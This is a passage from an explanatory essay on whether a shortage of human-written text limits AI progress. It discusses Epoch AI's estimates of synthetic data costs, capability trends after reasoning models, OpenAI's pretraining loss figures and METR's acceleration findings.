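The method also fails when all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, because every reward then equals the average and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, more computing will eventually produce a success. But once it always solves the problems it is given, only harder ones will help, and people must write many of those. Epoch AI therefore expects difficult problems with easily checked answers to become especially valuable.

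Epoch AI also estimated how much computing it would take to replace human text altogether. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens, which takes 6*ND* operations, and has an older model that took a tenth as much computing to train. By the square-root rule, the older model has about *N*/3.2 parameters. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, so the older model could write the whole training set in about 0.63*ND* operations, but the text would be no better than the older model. Epoch's researchers had found that letting a model reason step by step could improve its answers as much as ten times more training would, but that producing those answers took ten times as much computing. The better text would then take about 6.3*ND* operations, roughly as many as the training itself.

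If this is right, the whole project needs twice as much computing as it would with human text. Developers who quadruple their computing every year would make up the difference in six months. Epoch called the estimate very speculative, since no one had made the method work for pretraining a leading model. The method depends above all on telling good text from bad. Programs can check sums but not essays or historical explanations, so developers use another language model to evaluate those and risk training on its mistakes.

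Microsoft AI reports combining these methods to train MAI-Thinking-1. It pretrained the model on human text, trained it further on science, mathematics and code to prepare it for reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to solve long problems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists simulation and learning by interaction as sources of data that can grow quickly with computing power, and notes that reinforcement learning on generated tasks already plays a major role.

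### Whether progress slowed

Progress in AI capabilities has not slowed, by Epoch AI's measure. Its capabilities index combines many tests into one scale, so that it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Globaia, which charts the same index, gives 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The scores shift whenever Epoch AI adds tests and recalculates the scale.

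Progress therefore continued through the period when Sutskever and Musk said the text had run out. But models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. One possible explanation for the gap is that developers had run short of text for pretraining, and reinforcement learning had become the main source of progress. Another is that they still had plenty of text but put their money into reasoning rather than pretraining because it gave a better return.

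In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a more direct measure, the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed set of unseen data. According to Hindustan Times, the data is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 by late 2026, which means the models typically assigned the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

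In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3. The flat period, during which Sutskever gave his speech, fits what he said, but the later improvement is hard to reconcile with the end of pretraining.

This doesn't show that text was the cause of either. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The company changed its tokenizer during the flat period, which can shift the loss, and the test data is small. Large models were also expensive to run on the hardware of those years, so OpenAI had a reason to keep its models small even if it had more text. It has not said what it trained the newer models on, and they may have had more human text, better rewritten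 text, or just more parameters.

Epoch's index can't separate these causes either. Between 2023 and 2026 developers changed their computing, methods and data at the same time, and nobody trained a comparison series of models with unlimited human text. If a shortage of text had halved the rate of progress while better methods doubled it, the index would look the same as if neither had happened.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that models do much worse on the messy work inside OpenAI and Google. If he is right, the index is most sensitive to progress in the fields where reinforcement learning can replace human text. A shortage of data could be holding models back at other work without affecting the scores.

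In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts on commercial and safety grounds but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. There is therefore some evidence that data did not limit Anthropic's progress, but outsiders can't examine it.

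### Does computing now produce the data?

One can take the approaching limit on public text as proof that data was always a separate requirement from hardware. The stock of public text grows by at most 10% a year, whatever happens to chip prices, and developers now spend money and ingenuity on replacing text that they used to get free as computers became cheaper.

Developers are close to the limit of human text mainly because they have spent so much on computing. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, while the performance of graphics chips per dollar grew only 30%. The need for text grows with the square root of computing, so a developer with a fixed budget would need about 14% more text each year. At that rate, going from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion would take 23 years. It would take about nine if computing per dollar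 had doubled every year, as Moravec thought it did in the late 1990s. Falling prices alone would not have led developers to exhaust the web by the time he expected affordable computers to match the brain, so the limit is weaker evidence against his forecast than it first appears.

The substitutes could instead be taken as evidence that the forecasters were right, because computers can now produce their own data. This is largely true in mathematics and programming. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program for geometry problems that was trained entirely on synthetic data. Geometry, like chess, has exact rules from which a program can generate examples.

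For a general language model, the substitutes depend on human text that the model has already learned from. A program that rewrites web pages needs the pages and must already have learned to write. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's model already solved 15.6% of the contest problems when that training began, because it had been pretrained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts, and each attempt takes many operations. Training GPT-3 took only 3 × 10²³ operations in total.

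A developer could start such a network on much easier problems and work upwards, as AlphaZero in effect did by playing opponents as weak as itself, but nobody has yet produced a capable general language model this way. Until somebody does, the substitutes are good evidence that a shortage of text need not stop developers who already have a strong model, but not that a fast computer could have produced one without human text.
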